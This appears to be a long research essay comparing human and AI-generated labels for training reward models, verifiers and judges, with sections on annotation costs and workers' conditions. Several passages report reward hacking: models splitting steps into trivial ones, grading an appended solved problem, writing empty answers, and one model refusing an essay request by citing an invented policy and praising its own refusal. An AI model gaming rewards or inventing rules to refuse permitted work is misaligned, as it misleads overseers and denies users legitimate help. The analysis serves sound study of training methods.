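| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

The model trained on human labels used less than a third of the data, but it was the best of the three at finding errors. It was also the worst at choosing among answers. It beat the model trained on completion-based labels by 16 points at finding errors and trailed it by one point on best-of-8. A majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2, so none of the three models was much use for choosing answers.

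Human labels helped most on hard problems. On grade-school problems, the model trained on completions was better at finding errors than the model trained on human labels (74.0 against 68.2). On olympiad problems, the model trained on human labels scored 50.7 and the other scored 19.4, although the annotators had labeled only solutions to MATH problems.

### Why the order reversed

Best-of-8 does not check the steps in a solution. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of solutions with correct answers by hand and found that many contained wrong steps, with the share growing as the problems got harder. A process reward model that detects such a step gives a low score to a solution that Best-of-8 counts as correct.

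Suppose one solution says there are nine primes below 20, but then lists all eight and gets the correct sum, 77. Another leaves out the 2 and gets 75. Each solution's score is the product of its step scores. A model that is good at finding errors might give the first solution 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.08, because of the false count. If it is less sure that leaving out the 2 is an error, it might give the second 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.41. It then chooses 75, which best-of-8 counts as wrong, even though the model rejected the first solution because of a real mistake.

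Labeling through completions would mark the false count as correct, because a model can still reach 77 from there. This method estimates whether a solution will reach the correct answer, which is close to what best-of-8 measures. On ProcessBench solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, the model trained on human labels found the error 38.2% of the time on average, compared with 3.8% for a model trained on a public set of 440,000 samples labeled through completions.

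ProcessBench is therefore the fairer test of step labels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human labeling. PRM800K's problems and solutions also differ from those in the Qwen team's data, and either difference could account for part of the ten-point lead over the model judge. The comparison between the judge and completions is cleaner, since both methods labeled the same 860,000 solutions.

Human labels also lost their lead when Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods, keeping only solutions on which the judge and the completions located the first error at the same step. A model of the same size trained on this data scored 73.5 for finding errors and 67.6 on best-of-8, well above the model trained on human labels. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9 for finding errors with only a prompt. The January 2025 result shows that people labeled steps better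 than one ordinary model judge did at the time, but it is a poor guide to how they would compare with a current one.

### More checking in place of human labels

Later work tried to improve model labels by repeating the checks. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen3-32B check each of about 64,000 solutions 16 times and labeled each step with the majority verdict, using no human labels or answer key. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on these labels scored 67.5 for finding errors, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks.

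Giving the checker the correct final answer produced slightly worse labels, with a score of 66.4. According to Rahman and colleagues, the answer distracted the checker from the steps. It accepted faulty steps in solutions with correct final answers and rejected sound steps in solutions with wrong ones.

The researchers point out that 67.5 is well above the 56.5 that the Qwen team got from human labels. But their own model had twice as many parameters and learned from different problems, so the comparison is weak evidence about the labels. In a smaller but more informative check, the researchers marked 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with the majority labels on 89% of steps and with single checks on 76%.

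Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, ran the controlled comparison that was missing. They trained two process reward models from the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels. The other learned from the probabilities that the original language model assigned to a plus or a minus sign after each step. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are those probabilities at step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

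$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

For example, if the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 at the three steps of a solution, the probability that the first error is at step 1 is 0.1, at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. The probability of no error is the remaining 0.22, so the first error is most likely at step 3. The full method scores about 13 solutions together, because a language model judges more reliably when it can compare solutions.

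The two reward models scored almost the same on best-of-8, 60.1 without human labels and 60.0 with them. They differed when used to train other models. A seven-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with the human-labeled reward collapsed within 50 rounds, writing empty or nearly empty answers that still earned a high reward. With the other reward, the same model finished training normally and became more accurate. A general model did learn to exploit the reward model that used no human labels, but later and more mildly, by writing one correct opening step and stopping.

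To find out whether the labels or the training procedure caused the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third reward model using the same procedure as for the human-labeled one, but with labels from the unsupervised model. The empty answers disappeared, which suggests that the labels were the cause, though the researchers don't know why the human labels made the reward easier to exploit.

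This is the strongest evidence in mathematics against paying people to label steps, but it has one important gap. Gadetsky and colleagues give no ProcessBench score for the model trained on human labels. The unsupervised model averaged about 48, below the 56.5 of the Qwen team's model trained on human labels, so human labels may still have produced the model that was better at finding errors. The experiment shows that better labels for finding errors don't necessarily make a better reward.

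Rewards built from model labels have their own weaknesses. Rahman and colleagues used one of their reward models to train a seven-billion-parameter model, which averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when a program checked answers against a key. Before they got there, the model had found several ways to cheat. In one version, the reward was

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

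where $k$ of the $n$ steps pass and $y$ is 1 if the whole solution passes. A failed solution with three good steps and one bad one earns 0.30. If the model splits the three good steps into 19 trivial ones, it earns 0.38 without getting any closer to the answer, and models learned to do this. In another version, the model added an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the reward model graded that one. Rules about the format of an answer stopped this.

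### How DeepSeek phased out its experts

A proof in ordinary language has no final number to check against an answer key, and a proof checker such as Lean can't check it. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a system that initially used experts to teach a model how to grade such proofs, then replaced the experts. The human items in R-Few, by contrast, mainly guided which problems a model wrote.

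Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 contest problems that called for proofs and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematical experts scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. A verifier then learned to read a proof, list its faults and predict the expert's score. If the expert gave $s$ and the verifier gave $s'$, the verifier's reward was

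$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that its report followed the required format. A verifier that gave 0.5 to a proof the expert had given 0 therefore got half the reward.

This formula checks the score but not the reasons for it. A verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while describing faults that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore asked experts to grade the verifier's reports as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. Its grade became another factor in the verifier's reward:

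$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

The verifier now received little reward for a correct score supported by invented reasons. The average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier measured the quality of the reports, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it.

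The verifier then supplied the reward for a third model, the proof generator. This model wrote a proof and an assessment of its own proof. Its reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z)$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ depends on the self-assessment, and is the closeness of the model's own score to the verifier's, multiplied by the grade for its reasons. The table assumes that accurate reasons get full marks and false ones get none.

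| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correctly finds no faults | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Identifies the gap | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Overlooks the gap | 0.38 |
| 0 | Identifies the flaw | 0.24 |
| 0 | Declares the proof complete | 0 |

Admitting a flaw pays better than hiding it, and repairing the flaw pays best.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and the verifier needed new training examples. Experts took longer to label these, so DeepSeek first gave them several verifier reports on each proof to speed up the work. It then automated the labeling. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many independent reports. The meta-verifier checked every report of a fault several times, and the report counted as valid if most of the checks confirmed it. If enough of the reports with the lowest score were valid, the proof got that score. If no report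 of a fault was valid, the proof got 1. DeepSeek discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure supplied all the labels.

With a large amount of computing power for each problem, the final model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal performance. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier used to train the model. But when DeepSeek compared its model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of its own, the final verifier graded all three, and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to satisfy a version of that verifier.

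### Where people stopped deciding

It is harder to say when DeepSeek's training signal stopped being human-anchored. Even in the first round, the generator's reward for a proof came from the verifier, not directly from an expert. But the verifier had learned from experts' scores, as an ordinary reward model learns from labelers' choices. In the earlier rounds, experts also labeled new proofs by the generator. A developer could trace all the expert scores to the people who gave them.

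That connection ended when the automatic procedure began labeling new proofs. From then on, the verifier learned from pseudo-labels, which were verdicts that it and the meta-verifier had produced. People had written the grading rules, and their earlier scores had shaped both models. But there is no expert to ask if a proof from the last round has a wrong label, so by Phan's standard the models had become the verification authority.

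Shao and colleagues justify the change by reporting that quality checks found the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments". They give no agreement rate, sample size or breakdown by type of error. The missing breakdown matters most, because repeated checking removes only some kinds of error. Suppose each report independently has a 10% chance of catching a particular gap. The chance that all 64 miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But if the verifier cannot detect that kind of gap, all 64 reports will miss it, the proof will be labeled 1, and the next verifier will learn to treat such proofs as complete.

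The competition results suggest that this didn't happen often enough to do serious damage. They can't show whether expert labels would have produced a better model in the last two rounds, since DeepSeek doesn't report a version trained that way.

Mathematics also makes it unusually easy to hand labeling over from humans to models, because confirming a reported gap in a proof takes much less skill than finding it, and experts nearly always agree about the result. By contrast, if a verifier objected that a reply had advised a patient to stay on an antidepressant, a meta-verifier could confirm that the reply gave this advice, but not that the advice was a fault.

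### When every judge is a model

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) shows how far a chain of model judges can go wrong on tasks without a single right answer. The study treated the open model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold standard". This model scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its scores. These smaller judges then supplied the reward for training other models. Some gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

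Models trained with judges that scored immediately earned nearly the maximum reward, but their scores from the gold standard eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. Rubrics written by the gold standard didn't prevent it either, even though they brought the judge's scores closer to the gold standard's.

Judges that reasoned first did not solve the problem, although scores from the gold standard rose along with the reward. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B replied that platform policy prohibited it from writing essays. It then added a marker to suggest the response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers found much the same behavior in all 100 examples they inspected.

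The trick also worked on other judges. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compared the answers, this small model scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to target the trick, but the trick still worked.

A judge that scored answers immediately and one that reasoned first had almost the same agreement with the gold standard on ordinary answers (87.8 and 89.3 out of 100), but training with them led to very different results. A test before training would have given little warning of this, because neither figure covers the kind of answer a model learns to write when it is trained to earn a reward.

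This experiment used no human labels, so it can't show that people would have judged better throughout training. But anyone who read a handful of the answers could see that the model had stopped doing the task, while three kinds of model judge missed it. Human labels on a small sample of recent answers would have exposed the problem, even if they were never used as a reward.

### Human choices against a written rubric

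*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison of human and AI preference feedback. It concerns how AI agents should put things right after causing damage on a computer, for instance by posting a file with employees' personal data in a public channel. The agent could delete the message, restrict access to the file, tell the people affected, or do all three, and users may reasonably differ about which is best.

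Li and colleagues first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. They used the explanations to write a rubric with eight criteria, including speed, focus, the risk of new harm and respect for the user's choices. They then collected 1,130 comparisons of plans from 230 people, who rated each plan on the rubric and picked a winner.

They used this material in two ways. In both, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed ten plans and carried out the one that a second model selected. One selector was GPT-4.1, which compared the plans according to the rubric. The other was a reward model with only 0.6 billion parameters, fitted to the 1,130 human choices. Human evaluators compared the results on 50 tasks, and the researchers converted their verdicts into ratings like those in chess:

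| How the agent chose a plan | Rating above the unaided agent | Predicted share of wins against the unaided agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the rubric | 75 points | 61% |
| Small reward model fitted to human choices | 120 points | 67% |

A gap of 45 points means that people would prefer the small reward model's results to GPT-4.1's about 56% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned how people weigh the criteria in different situations, which a fixed list of criteria doesn't specify. In their data, people gave more weight to respecting the user's choices in mental health support cases and to speed in traffic routing cases.

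This is encouraging for human labels, since a tiny model trained on about a thousand human choices did at least as well as a far larger one with a rubric. Whether the tiny model was actually better is less certain, because the significance tests that Li and colleagues describe compare each method with the unaided agent, and 50 tasks is a small sample. The two selectors also differ in both training and the source of their judgments, since only the tiny model was trained on recovery plans. Fitting the same tiny model to GPT-4.1's choices on the same 1,130 pairs would have separated the two effects.

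The annotators also agreed with one another only slightly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 on the pairs that two people judged. The reward model could still learn from their labels because it needed only an overall tendency, so someone with unusual priorities would get the majority's idea of a good recovery. The reward model only chose among finished plans. No model was trained against it, so the study doesn't show how reliable it would be if one were.

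### Who writes the rubric

GPT-4.1's rubric came from people, but developers often let a model write one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the reward in either case as a weighted sum of scores on the criteria. People can therefore choose the criteria and weights even if a model does the scoring.

*RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, used 200 training cases to compare rubrics written by GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5 with a rubric that people had revised. The scores were broadly similar, but the human-revised rubric was generally stricter, mainly because people had tightened criteria that were vague or too lenient. Scores under GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from those under the human-revised rubric by 0.115 on average, about as much as they varied among GPT-5.1's own five attempts (0.120).

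Human revision of a rubric can matter even when it barely changes the average score. If people add one criterion that most answers already meet, the average hardly moves, but a model trained without that criterion can still learn to give the few answers that fail it, which may be the ones the developer most wants to prevent. The comparison also used human revisions of an existing draft, which tend to stay close to the original, and it measured scores on a fixed set of answers, not the models that training on each rubric would produce.

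Training on expert criteria doesn't remove the usual limits either. In what it presents as a demonstration, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model using about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria per prompt, with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. The model's average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. On separate prompts, the best of ten saved versions scored 0.795, up from 0.756, but choosing that version on the same prompts inflates the result. *Autorubric* also didn't train a comparison model on criteria written by a model.

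How much detail people provide seems to matter when a model does the rest. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent created benchmarks, including the tasks and grading criteria. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on the benchmark the agent created alone, which was too easy to be informative. The score was 83.1 when a person described the desired benchmark in one sentence, and 65.9 when the person wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and model judges checked whether the tasks were valid.

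### Learning from critiques

A judge that guesses between two replies has a 50% chance of picking the right one, so a correct choice is weak evidence that it understood the difference. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies about the causes of the French Revolution. A model judge picked the better reply for its structure and described both as factually correct. The human annotator had picked the same reply because the other one contained historical errors. Across several leading models, 20–30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique.

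Wang and colleagues therefore trained judges on people's reasons as well as their choices. The judge writes a critique and picks a reply. Its reward is 0 for the wrong pick, 1 for the right pick, and $1+\lambda$ for the right pick with a critique whose main points match those of the human critique, where $\lambda$ is a bonus of at most 1. Another model, GPT-5 mini, checks whether the points match.

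That last step depends on a model, but the human critique makes the model's task much easier. On 49 examples that the researchers had labeled, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it assessed a critique directly and 86% of the time when it compared the critique with the human one. The difference is large, though 49 examples are too few for precise figures. The human critique gives the model a person's reasons to compare against, much as a reference answer helps a judge.

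Most preference datasets contain no critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the bonus where human critiques were missing. This model had to keep learning as the judge changed, because a fixed version became less accurate during training.

The published averages overstate the benefit of critiques. The seven-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy is listed as 64.8% with critiques and 61.6% without, but the first figure omits one of the seven benchmarks, on which the judge did poorly. Across all seven, it scored 63.4% with critiques, a gain of 1.9 points.

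The critiques helped more when the judges supplied rewards. Wang and colleagues trained one model with each judge and compared the two models' answers. The model whose judge had learned from critiques won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. Four other language models picked the winners, but human evaluators would have been more convincing given Liu and colleagues' results. The study also did not include critiques written by a strong model, so it shows that reasons are useful but not that they have to come from people.

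### Learning from demonstrations

People can also influence a reward without judging anything. In July 2026, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined a program that checks answers with a reward learned from examples of human work. They train a second model, called a discriminator, to tell human outputs from the outputs of the model in training. Its estimate $D$ is the probability that a given output is human, and the reward is

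$$R = \begin{cases} D & \text{if the answer passes the check} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

An answer that looks human but fails the check earns nothing.

If a feature occurs in a share $\rho$ of human outputs and a share $\pi$ of the model's, the best possible discriminator gives it

$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

Suppose 60% of programmers' bug fixes change a single line, but only 20% of the model's do. A one-line fix that passes the tests then gets a reward of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If complete rewrites make up 5% of human fixes and 45% of the model's, a rewrite that passes gets only 0.1. As the model shifts toward small fixes and the discriminator retrains, the difference in reward shrinks. Once the two distributions match, every correct fix gets 0.5, so the reward depends only on correctness.

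Damani and colleagues tested this on 22,000 faulty Python programs with fixes written by people. The combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as the tests alone. The model trained on tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs despite an instruction not to, whereas the model trained on the combined reward made changes about as small as the human fixes. The model trained with the discriminator alone learned to make small changes but not correct ones.

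The human examples also helped when the checker was faulty. In a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, training on the checker alone led the model to exploit the flaw. With the discriminator, real accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and the model rarely exploited the flaw. In this case, the examples provided some information about correctness, because people's solutions didn't exploit the flaw.

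No program could check story writing, so a model judge compared each story with a human one. Training with both the judge and the discriminator kept the stories more varied and closer to human writing than training with the judge alone. When a different judge, GPT-5.5, compared them with human stories, their win rate rose from 2% to 22%.

A discriminator learns what is typical of people's work, which isn't necessarily good. Programmers' small fixes are worth imitating because someone has to review them, and the researchers had selected stories that Reddit users rated highly. If a developer used clinicians' past replies about antidepressants in the same way, the reward would favor similar replies, even ones that follow an outdated guideline, so someone would still have to decide which replies to include.

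## What human labels cost and how many are needed

Expert judgment costs far more than a model's. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgments from GPT-4, or four cents each. An expert who earns $95 an hour and spends ten minutes on an answer costs about $16, roughly 400 times as much. Besides paying the experts, a developer has to find and vet them, wait for their verdicts, and try to hire them again for the next model. The annotators face hardships too, such as losing a project without warning.

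### What annotators earn

In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers to help train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Most experts earn much less. Mercor, a company that hires professionals for AI labs, paid an average of $95 an hour, with radiologists earning up to $375, according to the Ben's Bites summary of a Financial Times profile.

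Rates for the same kind of work also differ widely between companies. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects the hourly rates that annotation platforms advertise. On December 4, 2026, the platforms' median rates had these ranges:

| Field | Lowest platform | Highest platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
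| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

Part of the gap is because the platforms hire in different countries. But even for jobs open to US residents, the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance combined ranged from $24 at one platform to $300 at another. Advertised rates don't show how many hours of work people got.

Mercor's contractors seem to work few hours each. *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), by two Mercor engineers, reported in May that the company was paying over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors active each week. That is about $470 per person per week, or five hours' work at $95 an hour. By August the total had doubled to more than $4 million a day for 30,000 people, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

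### What AI companies pay

Developers pay more than annotators receive. Brazeal and Shimozawa also put Mercor's revenue at over $1 billion a year. Mercor paid contractors $2 million a day, or $730 million a year, so they received roughly 73 cents of every dollar clients paid. This share is approximate because both totals are minimums. The rest has to cover recruitment, vetting, project management and Mercor's profit. At that ratio, an hour of work from an expert who earns $95 an hour costs the developer about $130.

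*How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting company's blog post, repeats an estimate from Time magazine that each major lab spends about $1 billion a year on human data. Suppliers' revenues make this plausible. Scale AI, one of the largest, took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang).

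Phan reports that labeling costs rose 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs rose 1.3-fold. He gives no source in his cost analysis, but both numbers match those in Zhu and Kang's post, which used revenue estimates for labeling companies. Zhu and Kang attribute most of the growth to Mercor, whose annual revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million.

Mercor's growth doesn't explain an 88-fold rise in total spending, because it added only $99 million to an industry in which Scale AI alone earned $870 million. If the industry earned, say, $2 billion in 2024, an 88-fold rise would mean it had earned only about $23 million the year before. The figure may instead be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which one very small company can dominate. Either way, it isn't evidence that a label became 88 times more expensive.

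Zhu and Kang's main claim, that labeling in 2024 cost 3.1 times as much as computing, also needs careful interpretation. They compared labeling companies' revenue from all customers with the cost of leading models' final training runs, leaving out research, failed runs and data centers. Phan treats $60,000 for 600 expert annotations as a known price, but it is also an estimate, based on Zhu and Kang's assumption of $100 per annotation.

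### The price of a usable label

Developers rarely publish what an expert dataset cost. Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark whose answer key Zhai and colleagues reviewed, is a partial exception. Its organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The prize pool averages $200 for each of the benchmark's 2,500 questions.

The price per usable question is higher. The 1,811 questions that Zhai and colleagues kept or revised cost $276 each in prize money, not counting the cost of the revisions. A buyer who accepted only the 668 that needed no changes would have paid about $750 each.

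Even these figures understate the labor. Contributors made about 28 attempts for every question in the final set, and most accepted questions won no prize. Many people took part for the chance to become co-authors, which a company can't offer for routine annotation. The prize money also didn't pay for the reviewers' or organizers' time.

Phan expects each Rich Annotation Object, his record of several experts' judgments and reasons, to cost $40 to $100, two to three times as much as ordinary annotation. Reviewing colleagues' assessments would add 30–50% to each expert's time, and recording reasons would add about 20%. Software and engineering would account for the rest of the increase. He thinks 200 to 500 items could change a model's behavior in one field, for a total cost of $8,000 to $50,000.

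At current rates for doctors, $100 per item looks too low. Split among five psychiatrists at $180 an hour, it covers less than seven minutes each. In that time, each would have to assess a reply, explain the choice and comment on four colleagues' reasoning. If the work took 20 minutes per person, an item would cost $300 in pay alone, and 200 to 500 items would cost $60,000 to $150,000, which is still little money for a large AI company.

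The number of items needed is more doubtful than the price. Phan bases his estimate on experiments in which a few hundred examples were enough to change a model's behavior, such as Chen and colleagues' work on illogical medical requests. He predicts that 200 to 500 records would reduce a model's rate of confident answers to contested questions by at least 20 percentage points. If a model needs 5,000 examples to learn to recognize contested questions, the cost rises to $1.5 million at $300 per example.

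Collecting a richer record from each annotator could also reduce the number of annotators needed. Phan cites a 2022 study by Collins, Bhatt and Weller, in which detailed probability judgments from six people carried as much information as single-choice labels from 51. If the same ratio held for psychiatrists, richer records would cost less overall even if they tripled the cost per person. But the study collected probabilities, not written reasons or peer reviews, so it supports only part of Phan's design.

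### Delay and scarcity

Even a developer with unlimited money would have trouble using people to grade every answer during training. Suppose each training step produces 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 answers, and an expert needs three minutes to grade each one. A team of 100 would take about four hours to grade a single step. Grading a run of 1,000 steps would take 171 days of work around the clock and cost about $39 million at $95 an hour. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists slowness, cost and disagreement among annotators as reasons that developers turned to model judges for continuous evaluation during post-training.

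A reward model avoids the wait for human labels, but the labels it was trained on become outdated as the answers it scores change, so it matters how quickly a developer can get new ones. If a training run takes two weeks and a panel of psychiatrists takes three to label the answers, the labels will arrive after the run has ended. They can still help with the next model, or show that this one shouldn't be released yet.

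The experts who grade one model may not be available to grade the next. *EuroExec* (2026), which used expert evaluators to test models on business decisions, warns that adding newer models becomes less and less feasible as the organization loses access to those experts. A new panel would give somewhat different scores, so a developer couldn't tell whether a change in scores came from the model or the panel. One solution is to pay the new panel to grade some of the old model's answers too. If it scores those answers five points lower than the first panel did, the developer can adjust for the difference.

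### Working conditions

Much of the burden of flexible annotation falls on the people who do it. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, describes Katya, a writer who had lost work to AI. Mercor recruited her through an AI interview. She had to pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Her team wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria for a company that managers called only "the client".

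The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was canceled. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on an apartment. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She was afraid that this job would vanish too, so she worked until she could no longer stay awake. Like most of the workers in the article, she used a pseudonym because she feared retaliation.

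Large projects can end just as abruptly. Futurism, citing Business Insider, reported that Mercor closed a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak, and that workers had understood it would last longer. Mercor invited them to join a very similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21, and justified the lower rate in its email by promising steadier work and more hours. Someone who had worked 30 hours a week would need to work more than 39 to earn the same.

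Brazeal and Shimozawa acknowledge that project leads at Mercor recorded some completed tasks in spreadsheets and issued bonuses by hand, so they could forget a bonus or mistype an amount. They say the company has since added an audit record for every bonus it pays through its platform.

These conditions matter for the labels as well as the workers. An exhausted annotator is more likely to overlook an error in a fluent answer, and one who expects the project to disappear has little reason to learn its guidelines well. Phan similarly argues that experts have an incentive to do the minimum when they know a majority vote will discard their reasoning. Nobody in these reports measured the effect on label quality, but a developer could measure it by comparing error rates early and late in a shift, or before and after a pay cut.

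They also make it harder to meet Phan's requirement that a developer be able to trace each judgment to a named expert. A supplier may know who an annotator is while the developer doesn't, and the annotator may not know who the developer is. If a label turns out to be wrong a year later, the project may have closed and the person who could explain it may have left. Traceability therefore depends on contracts and records that outlast the project.

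### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A developer who only wants to know how often a model's answers are good needs people to check only some of them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine a few human labels with many from a model judge. The developer uses the human labels to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's overall result.

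Suppose a model has written 10,200 replies to patients. The judge grades all of them, and clinicians grade a random 200:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians accept | 133 | 7 |
| Clinicians reject | 17 | 43 |

The judge accepts 150 of these replies (75%) and the clinicians accept 140 (70%), so the judge is too generous by five points on average. If it accepts 78% of the other 10,000 replies, the corrected estimate is 73%. In general,

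$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(f_j - y_j\right)$$

where $f$ is the judge's verdict (1 or 0), $y$ is the clinicians' verdict, $N$ is the number of replies that only the judge graded and $n$ is the number that both graded.

The clinicians' labels alone would give an estimate of 70%, with a 95% margin of error of 6.4 points. The correction reduces the margin to 4.8 points because the clinicians' labels are then needed only to estimate the average difference between the two sets of verdicts, which agree on 176 of the 200 replies.

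The method doesn't require an accurate judge. It does require the clinicians' sample to come at random from the same set of replies, and the judge must not have learned from those 200 labels. A poor judge makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. A later refinement gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they follow the clinicians' less closely. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of model labels, the human sample is worth

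$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times its actual size, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.7. Since 1/(1 − 0.49) is 1.96, the 200 labels are worth about 392. The gain becomes large only when the correlation is very high:

| Correlation | Value of 200 human labels |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |
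| 0.95 | 2,051 |

All this applies to measuring a model with a judge, not to training one against it. The correction adjusts an average and leaves each verdict unchanged. If a developer subtracted the five points from every reward, GRPO would make the same update as before, because it compares each answer with its group's average. The judge would still accept the 17 replies that clinicians rejected, and the model could still learn to write more like them.

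The correction also becomes outdated as training continues. The judge might go from being five points too generous to 20, and only a new human sample would show it. Checking a run 20 times with 200 labels each would take 4,000 labels, or about $63,000 at ten minutes per label and $95 an hour. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) raises the same concern about comparing models, since a correction that suits one model may not suit another.

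### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

The developers of the strongest models can expect only a modest saving in human labels. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5 when a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades. Adding model labels, however many, can therefore at most double the effective size of the human sample. They also proved that no other unbiased method can do better with random sampling and yes-or-no verdicts.

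For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, as many as the model. A judge that accepted every answer would be just as accurate, but its verdicts wouldn't help the developer identify the wrong answers.

| Wrong answers the judge rejects | Right answers the judge rejects | Correlation | Value of each human label |
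|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 100 of 900 | 0.67 | 1.8 |
| 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | none | 1 |

Every judge in the table agrees with the truth on 90% of answers, so agreement alone doesn't show how many labels a judge can save. Even the first judge, which rejects every wrong answer, also rejects an equal number of right ones.

The savings were often smaller in practice. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, in which experts had compared chatbots' replies. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give a probability raised the gain somewhat, but it stayed below two for models about as good as the judge. In earlier studies that applied such corrections to language models,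 the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

Without human labels to correct it, a judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and Model B gets the 80 plus 15 more. Graded against the judge's answers, Model A scores 95 because it differs from the judge on only five questions. Model B is more accurate but scores only 85, because it loses a point for each of the 15 questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

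The limit rises if the judge is better than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, a label can be worth at most four times its normal value. The limit also does not always apply to tasks that are much easier to check than to do.

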